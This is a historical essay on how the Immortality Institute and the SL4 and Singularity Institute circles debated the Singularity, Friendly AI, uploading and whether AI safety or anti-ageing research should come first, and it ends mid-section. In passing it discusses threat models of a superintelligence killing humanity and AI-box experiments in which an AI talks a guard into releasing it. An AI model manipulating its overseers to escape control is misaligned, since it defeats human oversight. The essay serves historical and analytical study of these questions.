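# Debates about the Singularity and AI risk on the Immortality Institute forums

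## The Immortality Institute and the ideas its members inherited

The Immortality Institute, or ImmInst, was an online organisation for people who wanted to end death from ageing. Bruce J. Klein founded it in 2002, and its forums became a meeting place for the life-extension movement. Some forum users expected that an artificial intelligence much more intelligent than any human would either work out how to stop ageing or kill everybody. The second outcome is the clearest example of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

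People on a mailing list called SL4 and at a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, had already worked hopes for the Singularity and fears about AI into a detailed argument by the time ImmInst opened. At least three people were involved in both ImmInst and this earlier group.

### The Institute and its forums

*The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), a collection of essays compiled by members of the Immortality Institute (ImmInst), gives the Institute's mission as "to conquer the blight of involuntary death". The word "involuntary" matters, since one of the book's reasons for wanting a longer life is that only a living person can change their mind later. The book dates the Institute's inception to 2002, as does the Lifeboat Foundation, another futurist nonprofit. The Institute registered as a nonprofit in Alabama, Klein's home state, and relied entirely on volunteers.

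Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Bruce J. Klein* introduced Klein as the Institute's founder. By May 2005 he was its chair and had spent months travelling across the United States to interview members of the movement for a film, *Exploring Life Extension*. Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein* (2005) reported that he had more than a hundred hours of tape, though the blog's writer found the network of contacts he was building more interesting than the film. One of those contacts became important later, when Klein began working with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

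Fight Aging!'s *Immortality Institute Redesign* (2008) reproduced the Institute's own statement, which allowed for several routes to the goal, "some more radical than others", and listed debates, films, books, conferences and research funding among the Institute's activities. Two of the radical routes, cryonics and uploading, often come up in arguments about AI. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Both depend on technology that nobody has yet built, so anyone who counted on them had a reason to care who would build it and how safely.

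In January 2011 the organisation formally adopted a second name, LongeCity. *Longecity.org*, Lifespan.io's profile of the group, explains that it did so because the word "immortality" put off both academics and the public. The group used LongeCity for its public work and kept "Immortality Institute" for the circle of voting members.

Fight Aging!'s *Visit The Immortality Institute*, written while the Institute's 2004 book was on its way to the printers, called the forums a "watering hole" for volunteers and young organisations. Its examples of current conversations were a proposed prize for long-lived flies, to go with an existing one for mice, and TransVision 2004, the yearly conference of the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The post is a sympathetic source, since the blog's author, who goes by the single name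 Reason, also helped to edit the Institute's book. It doesn't describe how the forums divided up discussion of AI, the Singularity and existential risk, or who ran those boards, and both remain unclear.

The forum threads may well survive. According to LongeCity's description of itself on Live Forever Club's *LongeCity* page, any visitor can read the forum. *ArchiveBot/Futurology*, a list kept by the volunteer web-archiving group Archive Team, has LongeCity among 85 sites "not saved yet", against 150 saved. That label means only that Archive Team has not copied the site, and Fight Aging!, which is still online, has it too. This history nevertheless relies on the Institute's book, mailing-list posts, a bulletin and blogs, not on forum threads or transcripts of the Institute's online chats. These sources can show who belonged to which circle and what the neighbouring groups argued, but they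 are a poor guide to what the ordinary forum member thought.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

The SL4 list took its name from "Shock Level 4", a label that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading figure, gave to the most startling class of future technology. It was for people who already knew the basics. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, whose moderators might step in. The Extropy Institute, another transhumanist group, lent the server. The list was active well before the chat. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed readers to recent SL4 discussions about building an open-source AI and about how the Singularity Institute should deal with the press.

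The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 around Yudkowsky's work and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the organisational side of the same project. It was still tiny in May 2004, when its new executive director sent its first bulletin to SL4. The bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), asked for $10,000 in matching funds towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. It also reported that the team that was to build the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and reason across the range of tasks that humans can, had only two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Three years later, about 600 people came to the institute's second Singularity Summit, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), an article in the magazine *Reason*.

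The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans exist and the future becomes hard to predict. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, in a summary that Centauri Dreams quotes, thought it plausible that people would "create (or become)" such minds fairly soon. The announcement of a 2006 Singularity conference at Stanford used the word more loosely, for a period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life, including death. Singularity Institute staff kept to the narrower sense, which is the one that matters for the argument about AI.

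Emerson's bulletin lists several routes to smarter minds besides AI: brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, biological enhancement of the brain, and uploading, which means scanning a brain in detail and emulating it on a computer. The Singularity Institute chose AI because a small group could start on it more easily and do more to advance it than it could with, say, implants that link neurons to electronics. AI also looked likely to arrive first, so Emerson concluded that anyone who wanted to hasten the Singularity should hasten AI, and that anyone who wanted it to go well should make sure the AI was safe.

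The bulletin also addressed people with medical goals. It argued that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so a safe Singularity would make diseases such as Alzheimer's and AIDS much easier to prevent and treat. The same reasoning could be applied to ageing, so its appeal to ImmInst members is plain. Members of the movement disagreed about whether that appeal justified putting AI ahead of biology.

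### From seed AI to takeoff

SL4's central technical idea was the "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own design. Programmers would build something much more modest than a superhuman mind, a program competent at AI programming, and let it work on itself. If the revised program is a better AI programmer than the original, it can make further revisions that the original could not have found, and the process repeats.

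In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave two reasons besides self-improvement to expect an AI to pass the human level. An AI could add computing hardware, which a brain cannot do, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. He concluded that AIs might improve "enormously past the human level", and quickly by human standards. The rest of his case requires only that this be possible.

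Participants on the list disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass human intelligence. In a message of May 2003, which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted in his reply, Goertzel divided them into two camps. One camp thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely. In this scenario, somebody has a radical insight into AI design, and the resulting system happens to improve itself along a favourable path, going from roughly human to far superhuman very fast. The other camp expected a soft takeoff, in which researchers approach true AI gradually. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) records that Goertzel considered this division the key point in the exchange. The speed matters because an AI with bad goals would first do damage in a soft takeoff while people were still strong enough to correct it, whereas in a hard takeoff they may get only one chance to get its goals right.

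### Why benevolence had to be designed in

The Singularity Institute launched *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length document, on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" as a technical term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and that benefit humans and do not harm them. The term covers any such system, however far it has advanced beyond that stage.

Yudkowsky assumed no upper limit on an AI's intelligence, so he ruled out trying to make an AI safe by keeping it fairly stupid or feeding it false beliefs. Such measures might work well for a while, but they would fail completely as the AI grew. He also refused to rely on force. Perhaps people could confine a superhuman AI against its will, but a cautious designer would assume they could not. Safety therefore has to come from the AI's goals.

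Yudkowsky thought that assuming a very intelligent machine would be decent, or that it would be hostile, comes from treating AIs as people. Stories about AIs as slaves, rebels or comrades draw on social instincts that evolved in human beings. He argued that selfishness is an evolved trait too, and he dismissed the idea of an AI staging a political rebellion as an absurd projection. A mind that did not evolve inherits neither resentment nor sympathy, and its dispositions depend on choices its designers make. This is why the document's subtitle refers to the "analysis and design" of benevolent goal systems.

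Yudkowsky wanted designers to build an AI that could work out the right action rather than follow a list of rules. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Because the right action depends on facts that the programmers may not know, a Friendly AI must not need explicit instructions for every situation. Ideally, it would act well even if all of its programmers had been wrong about what acting well meant. He admitted that a real design might have to trade away some of this ideal.

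Yudkowsky also took up a standard objection, that an AI could grant a wish with disastrous results. In the example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing machinery, wiping out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell at once that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He reasoned that people must therefore already have whatever it takes to make such judgements, and that if designers could build an AI that fully understood it, the problem might go away. But an AI could presumably understand what people mean by friendly and still pursue something else, so the design has to supply the motive as well as the understanding.

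Yudkowsky summarized the goal as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The mission that ImmInst adopted about a year later overlaps strikingly with this summary, though nothing shows that Klein took the wording from him. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, endorsed the document, calling it the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years.

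By 2004 the Singularity Institute had turned the argument into a policy of not starting any project that carried a major existential risk until it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Emerson reported in the bulletin that the theory of how to build the AI was nearly complete, but the theory of how to make it Friendly still needed a great deal of work. *Creating Friendly AI* was by then only an informal forerunner of the theory of Friendliness.

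### Two objections from nearby

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he sent to both SL4 and a separate mailing list on AGI, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to overlook the political process in making AI safe. Yudkowsky had considered political measures and opposed most of them. His policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign. This disagreement is related to the one about takeoff, because legislatures are slow and a political remedy looks far more useful to someone who expects AI to arrive gradually.

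The other objection came from inside the life-extension community, in the comments on an April 2006 Fight Aging! post, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. A commenter named Kip found the Singularity Institute's members far too confident of a good outcome. Another commenter answered that they were "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip asked why, in that case, they worked so hard to bring the Singularity closer. He could see one reason, that a careful group might get there before a careless one, but thought it unclear whether hurrying or delaying gave better odds.

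Emerson replied that the aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible, and to build it only if research showed that it was. Kip then quoted the Singularity Institute's website, which stated the mission as accelerating the Singularity's arrival, without that condition. Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date and had given a wrong impression. Kip had the stronger case on the published record. The 2004 policy supports Emerson on substance, but the same bulletin also describes hastening the Singularity as a goal, so Kip was right to see a tension.

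### People in both circles

The unnamed commenter who answered Kip asked whether he had talked lately to Yudkowsky or to "any of the Singularitarians on ImmInst". Singularitarians are people who expect a Singularity and want deliberate action to make it go well. The commenter mentioned them only in passing, but assumed that such a group existed on the forums and that a reader of a life-extension blog would know of it.

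The people involved are firmer evidence of a connection. Michael Anissimov volunteered for the Singularity Institute for two years before it made him advocacy director in April 2004, and ImmInst thanked him in its book that year for helping with the editing. ImmInst also thanked Justin Corwin, who reported to SL4 on his "AI-box" experiments, role-plays that test whether an AI could talk a human guard into releasing it. Tyrone Pow designed the book's cover, and a Tyrone Pow is among the volunteers thanked in Emerson's bulletin. The two groups also met at the same events. The Singularity Institute sponsored TransVision 2004, the conference that people were discussing on the ImmInst forums.

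This evidence shows only shared volunteers and a shared calendar. SL4's arguments therefore very likely reached the forums, but it is unclear how many members they persuaded. Emerson's bulletin lists donors, helpers and events but does not mention the Immortality Institute.

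## What the Institute's 2004 book said about intelligent machines

*The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a 2004 collection of eighteen essays, is the closest thing to a published statement from the Institute's members. Several contributors hoped that machines would help people outlive their bodies. The book hardly mentions the danger that worried people on SL4.

### How the book came about

In the introduction to the Immortality Institute's book, the editors recall that somebody approached the Institute about distilling the "lively and insightful debates" on its forums into a book. They wanted to cover biology, nanotechnology, cryonics and the "digitalization of personhood", as well as the moral and social questions that scientific books tend to leave for the last chapter. They decided that no single author could cover all this, so they compiled essays. They chose "the best in our eyes" from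 responses to an open call for papers, contributions by established authorities they had invited, and a few reprints.

Bruce Klein was the book's commissioning editor and Sebastian Sethe its editor in chief, and four others helped. Contributors gave up any fee, and the profits went to the Institute. When the book went to the printers, Fight Aging! called it "community-created". That describes the editing fairly, but the contributors who wrote most about machines were established figures with careers outside the Institute.

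### Replacing the body and brain part by part

In "Human Body Version 2.0", the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposes rebuilding the body with nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. He starts with digestion. Nanobots would first extract the nutrients a person needs from food and later carry nutrients straight into the blood, so people would eat only for pleasure. He then turns to the blood. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who has his own essay in the book, had designed an artificial red cell that would let people hold their breath for four hours. Kurzweil reasons that if artificial cells could also propel themselves, nobody would need a heart to pump them, and if they handled gases well enough, nobody would need lungs. He would keep the skin and the mouth, or at least their functions, because people enjoy them.

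Kurzweil treats the brain in the same way. Surgeons were already fitting implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease, and he sees these as the first steps. He expects that by 2030 billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries will exchange signals with neurons, each other and the internet, adding new connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion. The machine part would grow exponentially while the biological part stayed the same, so by 2040 the machine part would be far more powerful. On these figures, the original brain would end up as a small part of the mind it belongs to, without anyone having switched it off and started up a copy. Kurzweil's timetable has not held up well. He expected that by about 2010 people would routinely wear glasses or contact lenses that wrote images directly onto their retinas.

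Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of what became MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also envisions a wholly rebuilt person, but he starts from the limits of biology. Average lifespans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Cells make random errors of so many kinds that the body cannot easily correct them all, and it has no master catalogue to check itself against. Minsky therefore expects people to replace their organs as they fail. However, anyone who exchanged their brain for another would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". New tissue could still replace worn-out parts of the brain. The brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so the rest of it could retrain the new part.

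Even a brain that lasted for centuries would reach a limit to what it could learn. Minsky wants to add capacity, perhaps through millions of electrodes in the nerve bundle that joins the brain's two halves, and eventually to replace every part. He thinks this is feasible partly because brains tolerate much variation in their smallest components, so a replacement part need only have the same important effects on the other parts. Nanotechnology could also make the parts quickly. A million machines, each building a thousand parts a second, would make a trillion in about 17 minutes.

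Minsky also thinks that memories would take up little storage space. In the experiments that Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research reviewed, people learned and retained no more than about two bits a second. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a century would produce about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky admits that the experiments do not much resemble real life and that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as skiing. The figure is therefore a weak guide to how much information a copy of a person would have to contain.

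### Recording a personality

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who worked on information systems at the US National Science Foundation, writes that moving a mind from an old brain into a young cloned one would require storing it in a computer on the way. He asks why anyone would then put it back into something as vulnerable as a brain, when it could go into a robot or stay in the computer.

Bainbridge describes two ways of getting a mind into a computer. The structural method is to map the connections between a brain's neurons and reproduce them. Scanners could not do this at the time, because MRI generally could not pick out anything smaller than a cubic millimetre, which may hold thousands of neurons. He guessed that everybody alive in 2004 would be dead before anyone perfected the method. The functional method is to record how a person responds to things. Researchers could start on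 this at once, because each response is meaningful even without a theory of how the brain produced it.

Bainbridge had already recorded about 100,000 of his own answers to questionnaires. About 20,000 people answered a National Geographic Society web survey that included his question about the coming century, and he turned their predictions into 2,000 statements. Respondents rate how likely each one is and how good it would be. Another questionnaire lists 2,000 events to rate on 20 emotions and three further scales, for a total of 46,000 ratings. He had also written a program, ANNE, that compared a new event, such as a lecture to a sceptical audience, with stored ones that had aroused similar feelings. Bainbridge suggested that a computer duplicate might be more like him than he was himself, because people forget how they reacted and the program would keep a record.

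A stored personality does nothing until an AI program revives it. In 2004, Bainbridge reported that attempts to duplicate human abilities were "in hiatus" while researchers built tools to assist people. He declined to predict when anyone would simulate a real mind, but he was encouraged by the computer scientist Lokendra Shastri's model of memory, which implied that the roughly 50,000 episodes an adult may remember would fit into five megabytes. He concluded that people who were unlikely to live until the technology matured should start recording themselves.

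Such a record falls far short of a person, since two people could give the same 100,000 answers and remember quite different lives. Bainbridge concedes that the copies possible in his day were "low fidelity", and that a mind spread across a network might become "scattered, possibly incoherent". Yet by the end of the essay he describes the move from flesh to data as a liberation, reasoning that people are "dynamic patterns of information" and that whatever carries the pattern carries the person.

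### Would the copy be the same person?

Other contributors defend that idea, or a similar one, with examples from medicine and everyday life. The cryobiologist Brian Wowk points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients to 16 °C and stop their circulation for up to an hour, and that drugs can flatten the brain's electrical activity for many hours. Patients do not wake from such comas as blank slates, so a person can survive without a continuously active brain. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey adds that people don't need to keep the same atoms either. They identify with whoever will wake up in their bed tomorrow because that person's state of mind will be so like their own. De Grey therefore thinks people could survive through back-ups. A scanner would record the connections in a living brain, and after the person's death technicians would build a matching brain from new cells.

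These cases don't show that a copy would be the same person. Someone who sleeps through the night or recovers from deep cooling keeps the same mental pattern, but also the same brain, whose later state grew out of its earlier one. The two always go together in ordinary life, so such cases can't show that the pattern alone is enough to make someone the same person.

If technicians scanned a healthy woman while she slept and built a duplicate, both would wake up remembering her childhood and claiming to be her. But one could leave the room while the other stayed, so they would be two people. If the original then died, nothing about the duplicate would change, and it is hard to see how her death could turn the duplicate into her. Eric Rabkin, a professor of English, makes the same point about identical twins. He writes that however much information a copy shares with an individual, the individual's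 death is, from their own point of view, "death indeed". De Grey mentions the case of a back-up built while the original is still alive, but predicts only that such puzzles will not restrain people for long. People may well come to accept copying, but their acceptance would not show that the copy is the same person as the original.

A defender of copying could drop the claim that a copy is strictly the same person and say that what matters is that someone carries on with the same memories and plans. Mike Treder, a businessman and activist, comes close to this view. He imagines keeping copies of himself all over the solar system and living in many bodies at once, exchanging experiences daily. He asks "Will you still be you?" but does not answer.

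Gradual replacement has a better claim to count as survival. At each stage there is only one candidate for being the original person, and nearly all of yesterday's brain is still there. Rabkin tells the old story of a farmer who has had the same axe for twenty years but has replaced the handle three times and the head twice. He takes it as a sign that the lasting self is a fantasy, though a productive one. But if everyone is already like the axe, slowly replacing the brain's parts is no worse than growing up, provided the new parts do everything that mattered in the old ones.

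The inventor and musician Manfred Clynes doubts that electronic parts could produce consciousness. He argues that a computer handles a series of numbers and has no experience of time, so talk of uploading people is premature until somebody understands how consciousness arises. Minsky answers that philosophers who insist on a missing ingredient always assume what they set out to prove. He would accept a replacement part if it had the right effects on neighbouring parts. Parts that passed this test would preserve a person's behaviour, but they would preserve the person's experience only if consciousness depends on what the parts do and not on what they are made of. Minsky's case for survival assumes this without proving it.

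The wording of his essay also changed on this point. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote about designing "mind-children", a term he borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec, that would think a million times faster than people do. The Institute's reprint calls them "our new selves". The change is considerable because it suggests that people would themselves survive, rather than only leave descendants.

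### How little the contributors said about danger

Kurzweil is the only contributor who reports a fear of AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that computers would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and had urged scientists to connect brains to computers quickly so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence "rather than opposing it". Kurzweil replies that Hawking "can take comfort", since this work is well under way. He adds that machine intelligence will still belong to a "human-machine civilization" because it will derive from human intelligence. But deriving from human intelligence does not determine an AI's goals. Yudkowsky had argued three years earlier that an AI's dispositions depend on its designers' choices, and Kurzweil does not say how designers should make those choices.

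In the 1994 text, Minsky asks whether machines will replace people. He rejects the division into "us" and "them", and ends by saying robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He also warns readers to take care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people. The reprint omits all of this, so it doesn't directly answer the question in its title. Minsky may have made the cuts himself, so they are not evidence that the Institute's editors wanted to play down the risk.

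Two essays on whether immortality is a sensible goal mention neither Friendly AI nor any danger from AI, though they seem natural places to discuss Friendly AI. In "Some Problems with Immortalism", Ben Best, president of the Cryonics Institute, argues that people should aim to live a thousand years rather than forever. He calculates that if each year of life matters 98 per cent as much as the year before, an endless life is worth only 50 times as much as the coming year. He has little interest in the death of the sun. He says people who defeat ageing will have centuries to consider other threats, which are irrelevant to people who don't defeat it.

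This reasoning works only for threats that arrive late. Best does not consider a hard takeoff within a few decades, which could kill people before ageing did. He expects science to give people ever more sophisticated ways of annihilating each other. He also fears that people who add hardware to their brains or migrate to "other platforms" may lose themselves, which is a worry about identity rather than hostile machines.

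In "An Introduction to Immortalist Morality", Marc Geddes starts from the premise that life is generally better than death and argues that the quest for immortality is the foundation of ethics. He says people who expect to live a long time have to face the consequences of their actions, so they benefit from cooperating. His discussion of extinction is about whether life could outlast the universe's supply of usable energy, and he cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that intelligent beings might survive by thinking ever more slowly. His argument for cooperation would have been worth testing on AI, because it relies on people being able to strike back when they are hurt, and so would give a machine beyond human reach no reason to behave well.

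Of the seventeen essays before Russell Blackford's closing piece on the fear of death, four treat AI as a route to longer life (those by Kurzweil, Bainbridge, Minsky and Treder) and none treats it as a danger. These counts depend on the criteria used. An essay belongs to the first group if thinking machines, or human minds running on machines, are part of how its author expects people to live longer. It belongs to the second if its author argues that such machines could harm people or require precautions. Treder is a marginal case because he writes about copied and simulated people, not AI as such. De Grey's back-ups do not count because they would go into living brains. If any mention of a danger were enough, Kurzweil's essay would also belong to the second group because of his remarks on Hawking.

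The imbalance reflects the editors' priorities. They printed criticism, including Rabkin's view that immortality is a "self-defeating fantasy". The objections they raise in the introduction are overpopulation, stagnation and boredom, presumably because they expected general readers to think of those first.

None of this measures opinion on the forums. The editors do not say which submissions they rejected, or whether anyone offered them an essay on the dangers of AI. The authorities they invited did not speak for the members, and Minsky had written his article eight years before the Institute existed. In his essay, Geddes does quote an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees that the Institute had posted on the forums. The passage is about whether someone who lived long enough would still be the same person.

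## Whether AI safety should come before the fight against ageing

The Immortality Institute's 2004 book contained little about the dangers of AI. That year Michael Anissimov, who had helped edit it, wrote an essay urging life extensionists to work on preventing human extinction before working on ageing. The blog Fight Aging! later replied that ageing was already killing people and that the new dangers were decades away. Both sides argued in essays, on blogs and in talks. It is unclear whether members argued the same way on the Institute's forums.

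### The case for safety first

Anissimov's case, applied to AI, has four premises:

- If humanity dies out, everyone whose life medicine has extended dies too, and nobody remains to revive people in cryonic storage.
- An AI far more intelligent than people could cause extinction, and careful work beforehand could make this less likely.
- Few people work on preventing extinction, so one more person or dollar makes more difference there than in ageing research.
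- If humanity survives the danger, somebody will cure ageing anyway, perhaps with the help of a Friendly AI.

It follows that anyone who wants people to live very long lives should put safety first.

Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute when he wrote the essay. According to a biography on the futurist site World Transformed, he helped devise the Singularity Summit in 2005 and later became the Singularity Institute's media director. It is unclear whether he held any office in the Immortality Institute.

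In *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, Anissimov scores lives in "utiles". Five ordinary days are worth about 1,000 utiles, so a life of 80 years is worth about six million, and living for 10,000 years would add about 744 million. He puts the chance that cryonics will revive someone at a deliberately low 0.1 per cent, and the chance that doctors will then cure the person's ageing at 10 per cent. The expected gain is 74,400 utiles, more than the 10,000 or so he supposes the person would lose by paying the insurance premiums. Curing ageing for billions of people would be worth far more. But all these gains depend on humanity surviving, so he calls the probability of extinction the "gateway function" for every kind of life extension.

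He lists engineered viruses, nuclear war, nanotechnology and "human-indifferent superintelligence", and ranks the last as the most probable and severe threat of the next 30 years. He expects economic and social pressure to produce cures for ageing anyway, but thinks preventing extinction has a "loafer problem", in which everyone expects somebody else to do the work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison at the 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Ageing may kill everyone now alive, but a later generation could still cure it, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. He listed badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, and thought it could be a threat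 even in a soft takeoff.

Bostrom said that only four books in the previous decade had dealt with the subject. One was by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 per cent over 500 years, and another by the astronomer Martin Rees, who put it at 50 per cent over a century. Bostrom's own figure was 25 per cent. He admitted that all these numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He suspected that people are bad at responding to the size of a disaster. Participants in one experiment offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

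This is reasonable evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that more work would help. Bostrom conceded that nobody really knew what to do and that an idea that seemed good might increase the risk. He suggested Friendly AI research only as something to consider.

### The case for ageing first

*Reducing Future Existential Risks Versus First Things First*, a post by Reason on the blog Fight Aging!, responded to a post in which Anissimov told life extensionists that existential risks threatened them more than ageing, "which we will eventually defeat cleanly". Reason found this "too damn optimistic", arguing that even the younger people in the movement would die of age-related disease before a cure arrived unless an all-out research effort began soon, and that hardly anyone had started to build the laboratories and institutions it would need.

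Anissimov's answer was cryonics. Fight Aging!'s *The Lifeboat Viewpoint* (2007) quotes a post in which he said society should tackle ageing after it had "a handle on existential risk", and recommended cryonics for people whose bodies would not last until ageing was defeated. This answer is weak if the chance of revival is anywhere near the 0.1 per cent in his essay, though he meant that figure to be very cautious.

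In the same post, he wrote that defeating ageing only for humanity to destroy itself a few years later would be "worse than useless". That is an exaggeration, since a few more healthy years are worth having even if a disaster then ends them. Reason objected that people do organize against such threats as they become apparent, and if anything overreact. Bostrom's talk contains a reply to this. People learned to deal with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but there is no second try after an existential disaster. Reason's objection is stronger for a soft takeoff, where weaker AIs would give some warning, than for a hard one.

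Supporters of ageing research could also point to a definite programme. Aubrey de Grey described its goal as longevity escape velocity, the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year each year. The early treatments need not be perfect, because one that gives a 60-year-old another 20 years also gives researchers 20 years to develop a better one. De Grey put the chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years at 50 per cent if funding was good for the next ten years, but said unexpected obstacles could stretch this to 100 years. IEET's *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007) places his talk at the 2006 Summit, but an advance listing, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), does not include him among the speakers.

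Forecasts about ageing were not necessarily more reliable than forecasts about AI. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a prediction that within 15 years, life expectancy would be rising by a year every year. Life expectancy was not rising that fast when the deadline passed in 2021.

De Grey thought safety work should go ahead despite the uncertainty about AI. He advised the Singularity Institute, though he felt unqualified to judge its timetable and wasn't sure that a Singularity would be good. He supported its work as a defence against somebody else building an unfriendly AI by accident. Nobody knew whether Friendly AI was possible, but he thought it was worth trying.

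In the April 2006 exchange on Fight Aging! about whether the Singularity Institute was too optimistic, Anissimov told Kip Werking that he and his colleagues spent much of their time arguing that the Singularity was more likely to go wrong than right. Werking tried neither to hasten nor to delay the Singularity because he thought his contribution would be too small to matter, which was also why he did not vote.

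The comparison with voting is weak because a voter is one among millions, whereas the Singularity Institute was so small that another capable researcher might have made a real difference. Anissimov also thought the stakes were high enough to justify working for a tiny reduction in risk. But neither point settles Werking's earlier doubt about whether to hasten or postpone the Singularity.

### A worked example

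Suppose, for illustration, that launching a superhuman AI today would have a 0.6 chance of a good outcome, in which it cures ageing, and a 0.4 chance of killing everyone. Ten more years of safety work would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.8. Suppose also that nobody cures ageing in the meantime, and that people care only about being alive for the good outcome.

Someone with a 0.85 chance of living another ten years should prefer to wait, because 0.85 × 0.8 is 0.68, which is more than the 0.6 from launching now. Someone with a 0.30 chance should prefer to launch now, because waiting gives them only 0.30 × 0.8, or 0.24. The two options are equally good for someone with a 0.75 chance.

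Cryonics could change the frail person's answer. If it has a chance *c* of working once a good AI exists, waiting gives them a 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.70*c*) chance of survival. This exceeds 0.6 only if *c* is above about 0.64, far higher than the figure in Anissimov's essay. Commenters in *Best shot at immortality?*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, made similar points without the numbers. One advised people under 30 to try to live until longevity escape velocity and people over 60 to rely on cryonics. Another observed that, with cryonics, existential risk affects a person's own survival even if they die first.

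Better medicine could have the same effect. A treatment that raised the frail person's chance of surviving the decade from 0.30 to more than 0.75 would give them a selfish reason to wait, so ageing research and AI safety are not simply rivals.

Self-interest can also favour delay for a different reason. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted to the Extropians mailing list, den Otter (1999) told Yudkowsky that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could "transcend himself". In his view, any other superhuman mind would have that person completely at its mercy, so he did not count even a well-meant AI as a good outcome.

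### When everyone counts, including future generations

The frail person's interest may differ from that of the population as a whole. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 620 million in ten years. In the example, launching now would save, on average, 4.8 billion of the roughly eight billion people alive. Waiting ten years would save about 5.9 billion, or 80% of those still alive by then. Waiting is better for living people as a group, even though hundreds of millions of them would die before the launch.

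The case for waiting becomes much stronger if future generations count as well, because extinction would prevent all later lives, while a ten-year delay would only postpone the good future. Bostrom took this view in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He now summarizes its result as showing that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live, if they reduce existential risk. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would take away 1 per cent of its future, so the delay would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

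Anissimov's argument also depends heavily on counting future people. He imagines giving a million dollars to de Grey's research, which would supply about 2 per cent of the money for a project with a 25 per cent chance of success. If success gives five billion people very long lives, the donor's share is 25 million of those lives. He then imagines that the same money could cut the chance of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. With a quadrillion future people at stake, that is worth a billion lives, far more than the gift to ageing research. But if only the ten billion people he expects to be alive count, it is worth 10,000 lives, far fewer than the 25 million from ageing research. Anissimov made these figures up for illustration, so they can't settle the question. To justify his conclusion without future people, the million dollars would have to reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter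 of a percentage point.

Relatedly, Binder (2021) concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles on AI than would be best for humanity. However, people alive today may have a personal stake in the distant future. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment or uploading could make the far future the main influence on a living person's expected well-being. This gives someone young enough to wait a reason to care a great deal about AI safety, but it also makes dying just before a cure a much greater loss.

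### Bostrom's argument for moving sooner

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it were launched and didn't kill everyone, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 per cent.

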